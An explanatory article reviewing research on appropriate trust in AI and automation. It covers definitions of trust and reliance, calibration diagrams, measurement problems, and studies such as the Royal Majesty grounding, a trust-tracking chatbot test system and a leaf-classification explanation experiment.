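# Appropriate trust in AI systems: what it means, how it is measured and why researchers disagree

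## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Appropriate trust in an AI system is trust of the right degree or kind, enough that people benefit from a system that works but not so much that they accept its errors. Researchers in psychology, computer science and philosophy mostly accept this loose description, but they disagree about what makes a given amount of trust right. Much of their vocabulary predates today's AI. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and from research on pilots, ships' officers and plant operators who worked with automation, meaning technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process.

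### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite errors in using automation. Misuse is overreliance, in which people rely on a system when they should not and stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of a system that could help. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. When a dangerous condition is rare, most warnings from even a fairly accurate alarm will be false. Designers often set the alarm's sensitivity without accounting for that rarity, and operators learn to ignore it.

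*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review cited heavily in later work on AI, opens with cases of both failures. Its example of misuse at sea is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground off Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard, none of whom was hurt. Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite-positioning (GPS) antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone, so the autopilot no longer corrected for wind and current. Lee and See put the drift at 24 hours, but according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours. The ship struck the shoal about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The receiver's small screen had shown the change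 of mode throughout, and a second, independent radio-navigation receiver gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. Lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights and then discoloured water ahead, but the officer on watch took no action. He had also told the captain that he had seen a buoy when he had not, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. The Board listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first among the probable causes, which also included poor training and poor design.

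The case of disuse comes from the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff, of Harvard Business School, studied in the 1980s. Some operators there rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. They had run the plant by their senses. One told Zuboff that he could judge a furnace by the colour of its fire and felt uncomfortable away from the sights and smells. But other pulp-mill workers in her book came to rely on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it appeared on their screens, according to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review in The Christian Science Monitor.

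Laboratory experiments have produced both over-reliance and under-reliance with much the same task. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, a computer aid gave its verdict first. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so they were more likely to err by following the aid than by ignoring it. In other experiments, the students answered before seeing the aid's verdict, then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. The experiments do not show whether the timing of the advice caused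 the difference, because the first measured answers to each photograph and the others measured a single choice at the end.

Lee and See therefore ask for trust that fits what a system can do, a fit they call calibration. Simply increasing trust is the wrong goal. It might have helped the operators who rejected the controllers, but it would have made matters worse on the bridge of the Royal Majesty. Teaching general scepticism would have had the opposite effects.

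### Two definitions of trust

To say how much trust is appropriate, researchers must first define trust. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) reports that research on trust in AI most often draws on two definitions, which describe different things.

The older definition concerns people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another". The trusting person expects the other to do something important to her, and accepts being vulnerable whether or not she can supervise what happens. This willingness is a readiness to take a risk, and taking the risk is a later step. Trust also differs from predictability. A manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but sensible employees will not trust that manager with bad news. Mayer and colleagues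 limited their definition to a party whom the trusting person perceives "to act and react with volition", so applying it to software stretches it. Some philosophers go further and hold that people can only rely on machines, not trust them.

Lee and See, writing with machines in mind, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to harm. The agent may be a human or an automated system. This definition still includes vulnerability, but as a feature of the situation rather than something the person agrees to.

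The difference matters when people say they trust a system but don't rely on it. Wisniewski and colleagues imagine a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but takes her usual road instead. On Lee and See's definition, she may well trust the system without relying on it. On Mayer's, she did not trust it that morning, because she was not willing to depend on it. Wisniewski and colleagues combine the two accounts by treating the attitude as an input to the willingness to depend. On their account, people weigh how well they expect the system to serve them against how well they expect to do without it.

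That seems a sound way to connect the definitions, but it does not settle which of them to use when judging whether trust is appropriate. The driver could have an accurate opinion of her navigation system and still make a poor choice because she overrates her own knowledge of the traffic. Her trust would then be appropriate if trust is an attitude, but not if it is a decision. From here on, "trust" means the attitude and "reliance" means acting on a system's output or handing it a task.

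### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, using a four-step framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs are the information a person has about something, from experience or hearsay. An attitude is a partly emotional evaluation of those beliefs. It inclines the person towards an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a driver might believe that her navigation system found a quick detour last week, feel that it will get her to work on time, intend to follow it today, and then take the exit it suggests.

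Factors other than trust matter at each step. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of setting up the system and, above all, self-confidence affect whether a trusting attitude leads to an intention to rely on the system. Operators who had little trust in an automatic controller and a good deal of confidence in themselves tended to keep manual control, while those with little self-confidence tended to hand over control. In one study of an in-car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people had more confidence in their own ability than in the automation, even though it was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

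The obstacles between intention and behaviour are more practical. An operator who trusts a controller and intends to use it may get its settings wrong or run out of time to engage it.

Reliance without trust is just as common as trust without reliance. Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, describes a data analyst at a large bank who had little or no trust in the system that supplied most of her information but had to use it anyway. She kept parallel records and reworked most calculations by hand, and her reports took almost twice as long as they should have. *The concept of trust in interdisciplinary research on human-AI interaction*, an overview from the German research institute bidt, gives an example involving generative AI. An employee with little experience of making promotional videos has to deliver one by the next day, so he generates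 it with an AI tool and publishes it under his own name. Time pressure and lack of skill are enough to explain why he relies on the tool.

Refusal to use a system is also an unreliable sign of distrust. Another of Zuboff's sites was a bank that installed a program for routine credit calculations. Six months later, none of its twenty analysts had used it. They felt it intruded on the part of the job they regarded as thinking. "Why should I let it do my thinking for me?" one asked. In one of the experiments Dzindolet and colleagues report, only 23% of the participants explained their choice by saying they trusted the aid less than themselves. Written explanations don't always reveal people's motives, so distrust may have influenced some of the other answers.

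It is easy to mistake use for trust when interpreting survey data and usage logs. bidt cites a 2025 global study by Gillespie and colleagues that found people's use of AI had risen since 2022 while their reported trust had fallen. Anyone who measured trust by use would have wrongly concluded that trust had risen.

Whether people rely on a system also affects how much they trust it. Lee and See describe how people who distrust a system leave it switched off, see little of what it can do, and so have no reason to revise their opinion. This problem is worst for automation that carries out actions, such as a controller that runs a pump, because operators can watch it work only while they rely on it. High trust can persist in a similar way, because people check a trusted system less often and may miss the occasional fault that would have lowered their trust.

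### What trust rests on

Trustworthiness means the qualities that trust is supposed to depend on. For people, Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of candidates to three: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a colleague may deserve trust with an analysis but not with an important customer. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is wanting to do that person good, apart from any profit motive. Someone can have some of these qualities and lack others. An honest mentor may know too little to be useful, and an honest and able one may have no particular attachment to a junior employee who is thinking of confessing a mistake.

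Lee and See match ability, integrity and benevolence, in that order, with three properties of automation: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether people are using it within the limits the designers intended.

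The Royal Majesty case shows that good evidence on one basis for trust can mislead when evidence on the others is missing. The officers had strong evidence of performance because the GPS had proved reliable over three and a half years. The National Transportation Safety Board thought this may have been why they stopped comparing independent sources of position. Their understanding of process was weak. They relied on an alarm that compared the receiver's position with one that the autopilot calculated. Once the antenna had failed, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. There was also a problem with purpose before the ship sailed. The autopilot's manufacturer told the Board that it had expected another radio-navigation system to take over if the GPS signal failed, and that nobody had told it the receiver would switch to dead reckoning.

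Lee and See acknowledge that the parallel between trust in people and trust in machines has limits. Automation has no intentions, so any benevolence is that of its designers, although users may attribute motives to a machine that talks. Trust between people is also mutual, in that each side knows something of what the other thinks. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan showed this difference in an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could hand a pump over to an automatic controller or to what they believed was a human colleague, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Whether they delegated to the supposed colleague depended partly on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared. This did not affect whether they delegated to the machine, which was more closely tied to their trust in it.

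Trust in automation can also develop in a different order from trust between people, which often starts with observed behaviour and ends in something like faith. Operators who had read a description of a new system's purpose sometimes began with faith, because they had no record of its performance. New users of an AI tool are often in the same position, since they have a description of its purpose but little experience of how well it works.

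### Appropriate to what, and judged by whom?

If trust should match trustworthiness, whether it is appropriate depends on which part of trustworthiness counts and over what period. The officers' trust in their GPS looks reasonable given three and a half years of accurate positions, but it was far too high given the state of the receiver on that voyage. Another test could ignore the GPS's record and compare the small effort of reading a second instrument with the cost of a grounding, which came to about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. A third could ask whether the officers had good reasons for their trust, given that it did not change when the receiver failed.

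Whether trust is appropriate also depends on who judges it. The officers on watch had a map that showed the ship on its intended course. The investigators had the ship's logs and its correct position, and they knew it had run aground on a shoal. A definition of appropriate trust therefore has to specify what the trust should be appropriate to, and whether the judge is the user, who has only the information available at the time, or an observer who knows how the system performed.

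## Matching trust to capability

The oldest definition of appropriate trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace this idea to Muir's 1987 model for calibrating people's trust in computer decision aids. In 1994 Lee and Moray described calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capability, and in 2004 Lee and See based their account of appropriate trust on that description. Yang and colleagues have since narrowed capability to performance. Of the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, 16 used the term "calibrated trust", twice as many as used "appropriate reliance", the next most common term.

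In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. This was an early sign that calibration does not guarantee sensible use.

### Trust on the diagonal

Lee and See explain calibration with a diagram that plots a person's trust on the vertical axis against the automation's capability on the horizontal axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse. The area below it is what Lee and See call distrust, which may lead to disuse. Distrust here means only that the person trusts the system less than its capability warrants, and later writers usually call it undertrust.

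Suppose for now that both trust and capability run from 0 to 100. Someone whose trust is 70 overtrusts a system with a capability of 50 and undertrusts one with a capability of 90, so high trust is not a fault in itself. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that fits this view. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who had scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who are inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using, but they offer this only as a possibility to investigate.

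### Resolution and specificity

A person's trust can match one system's capability but not the next one's. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose three transcription programs get 60%, 80% and 95% of sentences right. One user puts her trust in them at 50, 70 and 85. Her resolution is good, because her trust spans 35 points, just as the programs' capability does, but she is ten points too low every time. Another user puts his trust at 76, 78 and 80. His average is almost exactly right, but he overtrusts the worst program by 16 points and undertrusts the best by 15. The first user only needs to trust all three programs a little more. If the second user did that, he would be closer to right about the best program but would overtrust the worst one even more.

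Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular situation. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode according to its own capability. With low functional specificity, she has one level of trust for the whole system. For example, she might trust a program at 75 whether it is transcribing speech, labeling the speakers or translating the result.

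| Function | Correct outputs | User's trust | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 95% | 75 | 20 too low |
| Labelling speakers | 80% | 75 | 5 too low |
| Translating | 50% | 75 | 25 too high |
| Average | 75% | 75 | none |

Her trust matches the program's average accuracy but not its accuracy on any single function. She might waste time rechecking transcripts that are mostly fine, then send out translations that are wrong half the time. Even the average is right only if she uses the three functions equally often. If eight in ten of her tasks are translations and the rest are split evenly between the other two functions, the program gets 57.5% of her tasks right, and her trust is too high overall.

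Trust has high temporal specificity when it changes as the system's capability changes over time or between situations. Suppose the transcription function gets 95% of sentences right in a quiet office but only 60% in a noisy hall, and eight in ten recordings come from the office. Its long-run accuracy is 88%. A user who expects 88% accuracy everywhere underestimates it by 7 percentage points in the office and overestimates it by 28 in the hall. If her trust had high temporal specificity, it would drop when she walked into the hall. The Royal Majesty officers' trust in their GPS had low temporal specificity.

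Lee and See argue that high specificity makes trust more likely to match the capability of a particular part of a system at a particular time. This is demanding for users, who may need separate information about each function and mode. A single accuracy figure for the whole program would not have helped the user in the table.

### The problem of units

All these examples give trust and capability in the same unit, so one can be subtracted from the other. Real studies seldom do. Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire and capability as an accuracy rate, and Lee and See's diagram has no numbers on its axes to connect the two. Suppose a user answers 4 on a seven-point trust scale and the system is right 57% of the time. Dividing her answer by seven gives 0.57, which looks like perfect calibration. But the scale starts at 1, so it may seem fairer to subtract one and divide by six.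 That gives 0.50, which would mean she undertrusts the system. Neither conversion is correct, because she never meant her 4 as a percentage. Saying that her trust equals the system's capability is meaningless unless someone provides a conversion and justifies it.

Many studies ask only whether people trust better systems more. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found this to be the most common method in the 96 papers they surveyed for *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. Researchers typically compare trust in a highly reliable system with trust in a less reliable one, and call trust calibrated if the first is higher. Wischnewski and colleagues object that this is only a relative measure, because people could overtrust or undertrust both systems and still trust the more reliable one more.

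Other studies correlate trust with capability, but a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of either. The two users who judged the three transcription programs would each score above 0.99, although one rated every program ten points too low and the other barely distinguished between them. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) measured what they called trust sensitivity, or how much a person's trust changes when the automation's reliability changes. This is closer to what Lee and See had in mind, but Merritt and colleagues noted that very sensitive people might overreact to a change.

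Researchers can measure trust and capability in the same unit if they look at people's actions instead of their attitudes. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images. Participants could check the images themselves or hand them over to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could use the aid's reliability to work out how many images a participant ought to hand over. Handing over 18 might then count as overtrust and handing over 10 as undertrust. The actual number can be compared with the ideal one because both are numbers of images. But the difference measures reliance, which is not the same as trust, since a participant may hand over images just to save work.

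### A system that began every session in undertrust

An arbitrary conversion can do damage once a system acts on it. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot test system that estimates the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness during a conversation, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It subtracts one from the other and responds when the gap is too wide. Fifteen people used the system, five each for tasks in hiring, finance and law. The system classified all 15 sessions as "under-trust" at the start, before the participants had exchanged any messages with the chatbot.

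The problem came from the starting values. For the chatbot's trustworthiness, Ding and colleagues used 0.925, the underlying language model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. For the user's trust, they averaged answers to a seven-point questionnaire after subtracting one from each and dividing by six. These trust scores ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, with a mean of 0.658. Participants' stated intention to trust the chatbot averaged about 5 out of 7, so they were not especially wary. But the system allowed a gap of only 0.06 to 0.08 between trust and trustworthiness, depending on the task, so a participant would have had to average more than 6 out of 7 to start out calibrated. Ding and colleagues also did not reverse the scores for concern about privacy, so participants who worried more about privacy received higher trust scores.

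Ding and colleagues attribute the opening state to a "measurement mismatch". The benchmark measured the model's general ability, which may differ from its ability to analyse a legal dispute or a set of accounts, and nobody had shown that a given questionnaire score was equivalent to the same benchmark score. The mistake matters because the system's standard response to undertrust was to assure users that it performed well in general and that they could rely on it. Fifteen people are too few to show much about users, and the researchers themselves assessed the chatbot's faults during the sessions. Neither limitation affects the opening result, which follows from arithmetic.

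The size of the gap was as hard to interpret as its direction. Ding and colleagues set the smallest tolerance for legal tasks, where they judged the stakes to be highest, so that the system would respond most readily there. But the gap exceeded the tolerance in only 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% in hiring and 82% in finance. The gaps in the legal sessions were smaller, so the stricter limit did not make the system respond more often.

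### Trust as a probability

One response to the problem of units is to express both trust and capability as the probability that the system will do some specified thing. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call this specified thing a contract in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argue that all trust between people and AI is trust in some contract, and that any discussion of that trust must make the contract explicit. The contract can be any useful behaviour, not just accuracy at the task developers trained the model to do.

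*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a definition of appropriate trust, which Mehrotra and colleagues quote in their review. Trust is appropriate if the probability a person assigns to the system fulfilling the contract equals the probability that it will. For instance, the contract might be that a program transcribes a ten-minute recording with no more than five mistakes. If a user puts the chance of this at 0.8, and the program does so for eight in ten such recordings, her trust is appropriate.

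Zahedi and colleagues also describe how the person arrives at her probability. She does not know exactly what kind of system she has in front of her, so she considers several possibilities, which they call models. For each model, she multiplies the chance that such a system would fulfil the contract by the chance that the model is the true one. Then she adds up the results:

P(person) = Σ P(contract fulfilled | model) × P(model)

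Her trust is appropriate if this sum equals the system's real probability of success.

In one of their experimental scenarios, a robot had to put a heavy block on top of another block. Participants learned that they were equally likely to see a robot that could lift heavy blocks or one that could not. Suppose a participant gives the strong robot a 90% chance of success and the weak one no chance. Her estimate is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.45. This is sensible given what she knows, but her trust cannot be appropriate under the definition. If those chances are accurate, she undertrusts the strong robot by 0.45 and overtrusts the weak one by the same amount. Applying the definition therefore requires knowing which robot it is. Once she has watched the robot lift the block, she can rule out the weak one, and her estimate rises to 0.9.

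The experiment supports the idea that trust follows beliefs of this kind. The 123 participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after watching a video of a robot. Trust rose when the robot did what they wanted and, across all scenarios combined, fell when it did not. The exception was a robot that reached its goal in a needlessly roundabout way. Participants trusted it more afterwards, although Zahedi and colleagues had expected the opposite. The experiment did not test the equality, because the researchers never compared a participant's probability with the robot's rate of success.

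Expressing both numbers as probabilities solves the problem of units only if they refer to the same contract. Ding and colleagues also interpreted their two scores as probabilities that the system was trustworthy, but the scores were still not comparable because one came from a questionnaire about attitudes and the other from an academic test. To apply the definition, a researcher has to ask people how likely the system is to achieve a particular outcome and then measure how often it does. The researcher also has to choose which measure of performance to use.

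Defining trust as a probability also changes what has to match the system's capability. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs, and a probability estimate is one of those beliefs. Two passengers may agree that a self-driving car has a 99.9% chance of getting them home safely, though one dozes and the other grips the seat. Under the probability definition, either both have appropriate trust or neither does, because their estimates are the same. Even a correct estimate doesn't settle whether to rely on the system. For that, Zahedi and colleagues add the gain from success, the loss from failure and the loss from declining to use the system.

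### Ranking the person and the system

A different definition depends only on who is better at the task, so it needs neither questionnaires nor probabilities. In *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024) had 160 participants estimate the calories in pictures of food with help from an AI assistant. For each dish, participants said whether they thought the assistant could estimate better than they could, then chose whose answer to use. Trust was appropriate if the participant chose the one she thought better and that one was in fact at least as good. The researchers judged who was better by whose guess was closer to the correct answer, which required no conversion because both errors were in calories. If the correct answer was 97, for example, a guess of 66 beat a guess of 143.

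This loses a lot of detail, because a participant who thinks the assistant is slightly better than herself gets the same classification as one who thinks it is infallible. Each classification also depends on a single dish, so someone who correctly believes that the assistant is better in general, and follows it, counts as overtrusting whenever it makes the worse guess.

On the other hand, including the choice revealed cases that a comparison of trust with capability would have missed, in which participants chose against their own view of who was better. These cases made up about 40% of choices among participants who saw only basic explanations from the assistant. Mehrotra and colleagues class them as inconsistent rather than as overtrust or undertrust.

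### Capability without integrity

On all these definitions, trustworthiness depends on how well the system does something. Lee and See label the horizontal axis of their diagram as both capability and trustworthiness, although in the same paper they base trust on process and purpose as well as performance. A system can be very capable and still not deserve much trust. For example, a chatbot might answer questions about medicines correctly nine times out of ten while its operator sells records of the conversations. A user who expects it to be right that often is perfectly calibrated to its accuracy, even if she wrongly believes that her questions stay private.

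A defender of contracts could reply that privacy is a second contract, and that the user's trust in that one is far too high. Jacovi and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that transparency, for example, can be a contract. Zahedi and colleagues tested something similar with a robot that was supposed to help the participant's friend win a block-stacking competition but, in one version, helped the friend's rival. Contracts can therefore cover some of what Lee and See mean by purpose. They are less suited to integrity, because a contract has to be explicit and people want integrity most in situations that nobody thought to list. A client who trusts an adviser's integrity expects him to act on decent principles whatever comes up, so estimating how likely he is to keep each promise he has made would leave out most of what she expects of him.

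The calorie study shows how hard it is to include integrity in the benchmark. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that appropriate trust requires more than a correct belief about ability, and they wrote explanations in which the assistant stressed its honesty, transparency or fairness. Trust was appropriate in 55% of cases with the fairness explanations, which disclosed possible bias in the data or the process, compared with 42% with the basic explanations. But the researchers still defined the assistant's trustworthiness as how well it estimated calories. If the assistant had misled participants about its data but guessed just as well, its trustworthiness score would have been the same.

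## Perceived against actual performance: Yang et al.

The calorie study compared the system with the person using it. A much-cited definition instead compares the system with what people think of it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, define appropriate trust as "the alignment between the perceived and actual performance of the system". They credit the idea to two papers on decision aids, by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) and McBride and Morgan (2010), but Mehrotra and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues for the definition in both their introduction and their table of definitions.

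Read literally, the definition is about belief, like Zahedi and colleagues' probability definition. But Yang and colleagues scored people's decisions in the experiment they published with their definition.

### Two kinds of appropriate trust in one paper

Yang and colleagues take their definition of trust from Madsen and Gregor, who wrote it in 2000 for computer decision aids. Under this definition, people trust an aid to the degree that they are confident in its recommendations, decisions and actions and would act on them. This is closer to Mayer and colleagues' view of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable than to Lee and See's view of it as an attitude, because readiness to act is part of trust rather than a later step.

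Yang and colleagues then add a table that sorts each decision a user makes about a recommendation:

| | Recommendation is correct | Recommendation is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| User follows it | Appropriate trust | Overtrust |
| User does not follow it | Undertrust | Appropriate trust |

The table doesn't require the scales for trust and capability that Lee and See's diagonal does, because a recommendation is either right or wrong and a user either follows it or doesn't. It also separates two errors that a simple trust score doesn't distinguish: following a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one. Yang and colleagues urge researchers to stop measuring only whether an explanation increases trust, because some of the increase may be overtrust, which researchers would then count as a success.

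Mehrotra and colleagues quote the sentence about alignment and the rule from the table as a single definition. The two are easy to confuse because both concern a match between the user and the system, but the sentence is about whether the user's belief matches the facts, and the rule is about whether the user's action does.

### The leaf experiment

The participants were 33 staff members of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Sixteen analysed data for their jobs or had a background in machine learning, and the remaining 17 came from other disciplines or administration. Yang and colleagues asked them to imagine they were assistant botanists identifying leaves with the help of a classifier, a program that assigns each leaf to a species. The researchers chose leaves because most people can compare two of them but cannot name the species unaided.

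The classifier used 14 measured features of each leaf, such as how elongated it was, and had an accuracy of 71% on ten species. To explain a recommendation, the researchers displayed leaves from the training data that resembled the one in question, including similar leaves from other species. Each leaf appeared either as a greyscale photograph or as a rose chart, a circular diagram of its features, and the examples were arranged in a grid, a tree or a network graph. These six combinations, plus a condition without explanations for each leaf format, made eight conditions.

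Every participant completed all eight conditions in two sessions of about an hour and a half, two to five days apart. The researchers presented the conditions as different classifiers, although the same one produced all the recommendations. Each condition had 4 practice trials and 27 main trials, which gave 7,128 main trials for analysis. In every condition the classifier was right in 20 of the 27 main trials (74%), and its errors came at the same points in the sequence.

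In each trial, participants saw a leaf and a recommended species, and chose "Follow" or "Don't Follow". They rated how comfortable they felt about the decision from 1 to 7 and, if there was an explanation, how helpful it was. Then they learned whether the classifier had been right and whether their decision had been good. They could also adjust a "trust meter" throughout, from −100 (complete distrust) to +100 (complete trust).

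These answers yielded four measures of trust. Appropriate trust was the percentage of the 27 decisions that were good. Overtrust was the percentage in which the participant followed an incorrect recommendation, and undertrust was the percentage in which the participant rejected a correct one. Self-confidence was the average comfort rating.

Self-confidence is an odd measure of trust in a classifier. Madsen and Gregor wrote about confidence in the aid, but the question was about the participant's own decision. A participant who rejected a recommendation and felt very comfortable with that decision would score 7, despite being confident that the classifier was wrong. The researchers had first used the word "confident", but people in the pilot study could not tell whether it referred to the classifier or to their decision. The researchers changed it to "comfortable", which made clear that the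 question was about the decision.

### Photographs beat rose charts

Explanations improved decisions, and photographs improved them far more than rose charts did. The table below gives each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with its 95% confidence interval. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. Yang and colleagues chose these figures as examples from a larger set of comparisons, so they show the rough size of the effects and are not averages over all conditions.

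| Measure | Explanation against none | Photographs against rose charts |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 0.84 (0.58 to 1.11) | 1.90 (1.60 to 2.20) |
| Overtrust | −1.01 (−1.66 to −0.42) | −1.63 (−1.88 to −1.40) |
| Undertrust | −0.41 (−0.58 to −0.22), photographs only | −1.13 (−1.33 to −0.90) |
| Self-confidence | 0.84 (0.54 to 1.11) | 1.43 (1.23 to 1.64) |

With the best explanations, participants made good decisions almost every time. Rose charts reduced overtrust, but their effect on undertrust was unclear. The layout mattered less. The grid, tree and graph led to similar decisions when they showed photographs. With rose charts, participants found the grid easiest to understand but made better decisions with the tree, so feeling that they understood an explanation was a poor guide to how well they used it. Expertise in machine learning, familiarity with leaves and a general tendency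 to trust had no clear effect on the share of good decisions.

The trust meter followed a similar pattern. Participants with photographs tended to lower it after an incorrect recommendation, even before they learned of the error. Those with rose charts mostly didn't move it until they received feedback, and then moved it sharply.

This is fairly strong evidence about explanations. Each participant served as their own control, the order of the classifier's errors was constant, and the largest effects are far from zero. The sample was small and came from one laboratory, which is a reason for caution about other people and other tasks but does not cast much doubt on the result for these participants.

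### A perception nobody measured

It is hard to call the result a change in appropriate trust as the paper defines it, because the researchers did not ask participants how well they thought the classifier performed. Participants rated only how helpful the explanation was and how comfortable they were with the decision. The trust meter came closest to measuring perceived performance, but Yang and colleagues analysed only whether it went up or down. Its position would have been hard to use anyway, because points on the meter did not correspond to rates of accuracy.

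The design also held perceived performance nearly constant. At the start, the researchers told participants that all the classifiers made correct recommendations about 70–90% of the time, so that everyone would have the same expectation. The true figure for the main trials was 74%, so a participant who believed the instruction could have underestimated it by at most 4 percentage points or overestimated it by at most 16 before seeing any leaves. The feedback then showed participants in every condition the same record of 20 correct recommendations out of 27.

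If perceived and actual performance were both about the same in all eight conditions, the alignment between them was too. But the share of good decisions differed greatly between conditions, so the explanations probably changed something other than this alignment.

Participants may still have perceived accuracy differently across conditions. They believed they were working with different classifiers, and a persuasive set of photographs could have made one seem more accurate than another. Asking them before and after each condition how many of the next 100 recommendations they expected to be right would have shown whether this happened.

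The photographs more likely improved decisions by helping people judge the leaves. The classifier used the features shown in the rose charts, not the photographs, so the charts represented how it worked more faithfully. Yang and colleagues suggest that photographs did better partly because they contain details missing from the 14 features. A participant who saw that a leaf looked nothing like the hazel leaves beside it could reject "hazel" without judging the classifier's general accuracy.

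How accurately participants perceive the classifier's performance doesn't determine how appropriately they trust it. Suppose one participant believes, correctly, that the classifier is right 74% of the time, and follows every recommendation because she can't tell which ones are wrong. In the table, 26% of her decisions count as overtrust. Another participant thinks the classifier is right only half the time, but he knows leaves well enough to follow every correct recommendation and reject every wrong one. All his decisions count as appropriate trust, even though he underestimates the classifier's accuracy by 24 percentage points.

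Matching one's behaviour to the classifier's accuracy worsens the expected score. The table below gives this score for four ways of making the 27 decisions.

| Way of deciding | Appropriate trust | Overtrust | Undertrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Reject every recommendation | 26% | 0% | 74% |
| Follow at random, 74% of the time | 62% | 19% | 19% |
| Follow only the correct ones | 100% | 0% | 0% |

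The person in the third row does worse than someone who follows every recommendation, although she looks calibrated because she follows the classifier exactly as often as it is right. She does worse because she chooses at random which recommendations to follow. A high score depends on telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and knowing the classifier's overall accuracy does not help with that.

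The definition fits the table better if "performance" means performance on a single recommendation. A participant would then perceive good performance when she thinks that particular answer is right. If she follows a recommendation exactly when she thinks it is right, a good decision is one in which her perception matched the facts. Appropriate trust would then be very specific in Lee and See's sense, because it would apply to one output at a time.

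This is a reasonable reading, and Yang and colleagues come near it when they connect appropriate trust with recognising when the system is incorrect. But it holds only if people follow a recommendation exactly when they think it is right. That is plausible for participants playing botanists, who had nothing to gain by doing otherwise, but much less so for a doctor who orders a cheap test because a program has warned of a disease she thinks the patient probably doesn't have. The reading also reduces degrees of belief to yes or no. A participant who thinks a recommendation is 55% likely to be right and one who is certain of it both follow it, and if it is wrong, both are counted as overtrusting to the same degree.

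### Willingness to act as a defence

The best defence of the measure is that, for Yang and colleagues, trust includes a willingness to act, so counting the recommendations people follow is a direct way to observe part of their trust. Critics who separate trust from reliance will object that following a recommendation is only reliance. The objection has much less force under Madsen and Gregor's definition, because someone who is never willing to act on a system's advice does not fully trust it, whatever she says about it.

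Other researchers preferred to measure behaviour for practical reasons. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) cite earlier work suggesting that self-reported trust may be a poor indicator of how people act. They argue that behaviour is what ultimately matters in AI-assisted decisions. They measured trust by how often people agreed with the AI's prediction and how often people chose it as their final answer.

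The defence justifies the measure but not the definition. If trust is partly a willingness to act, then appropriate trust should be an appropriate willingness to act, and the table is a fair attempt to define that. But this account leaves out perceived performance. To keep it in the definition, Yang and colleagues would have to return to treating trust as a belief about the system, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does. In that paper, trust makes a user more likely to accept a recommendation but is distinct from accepting it.

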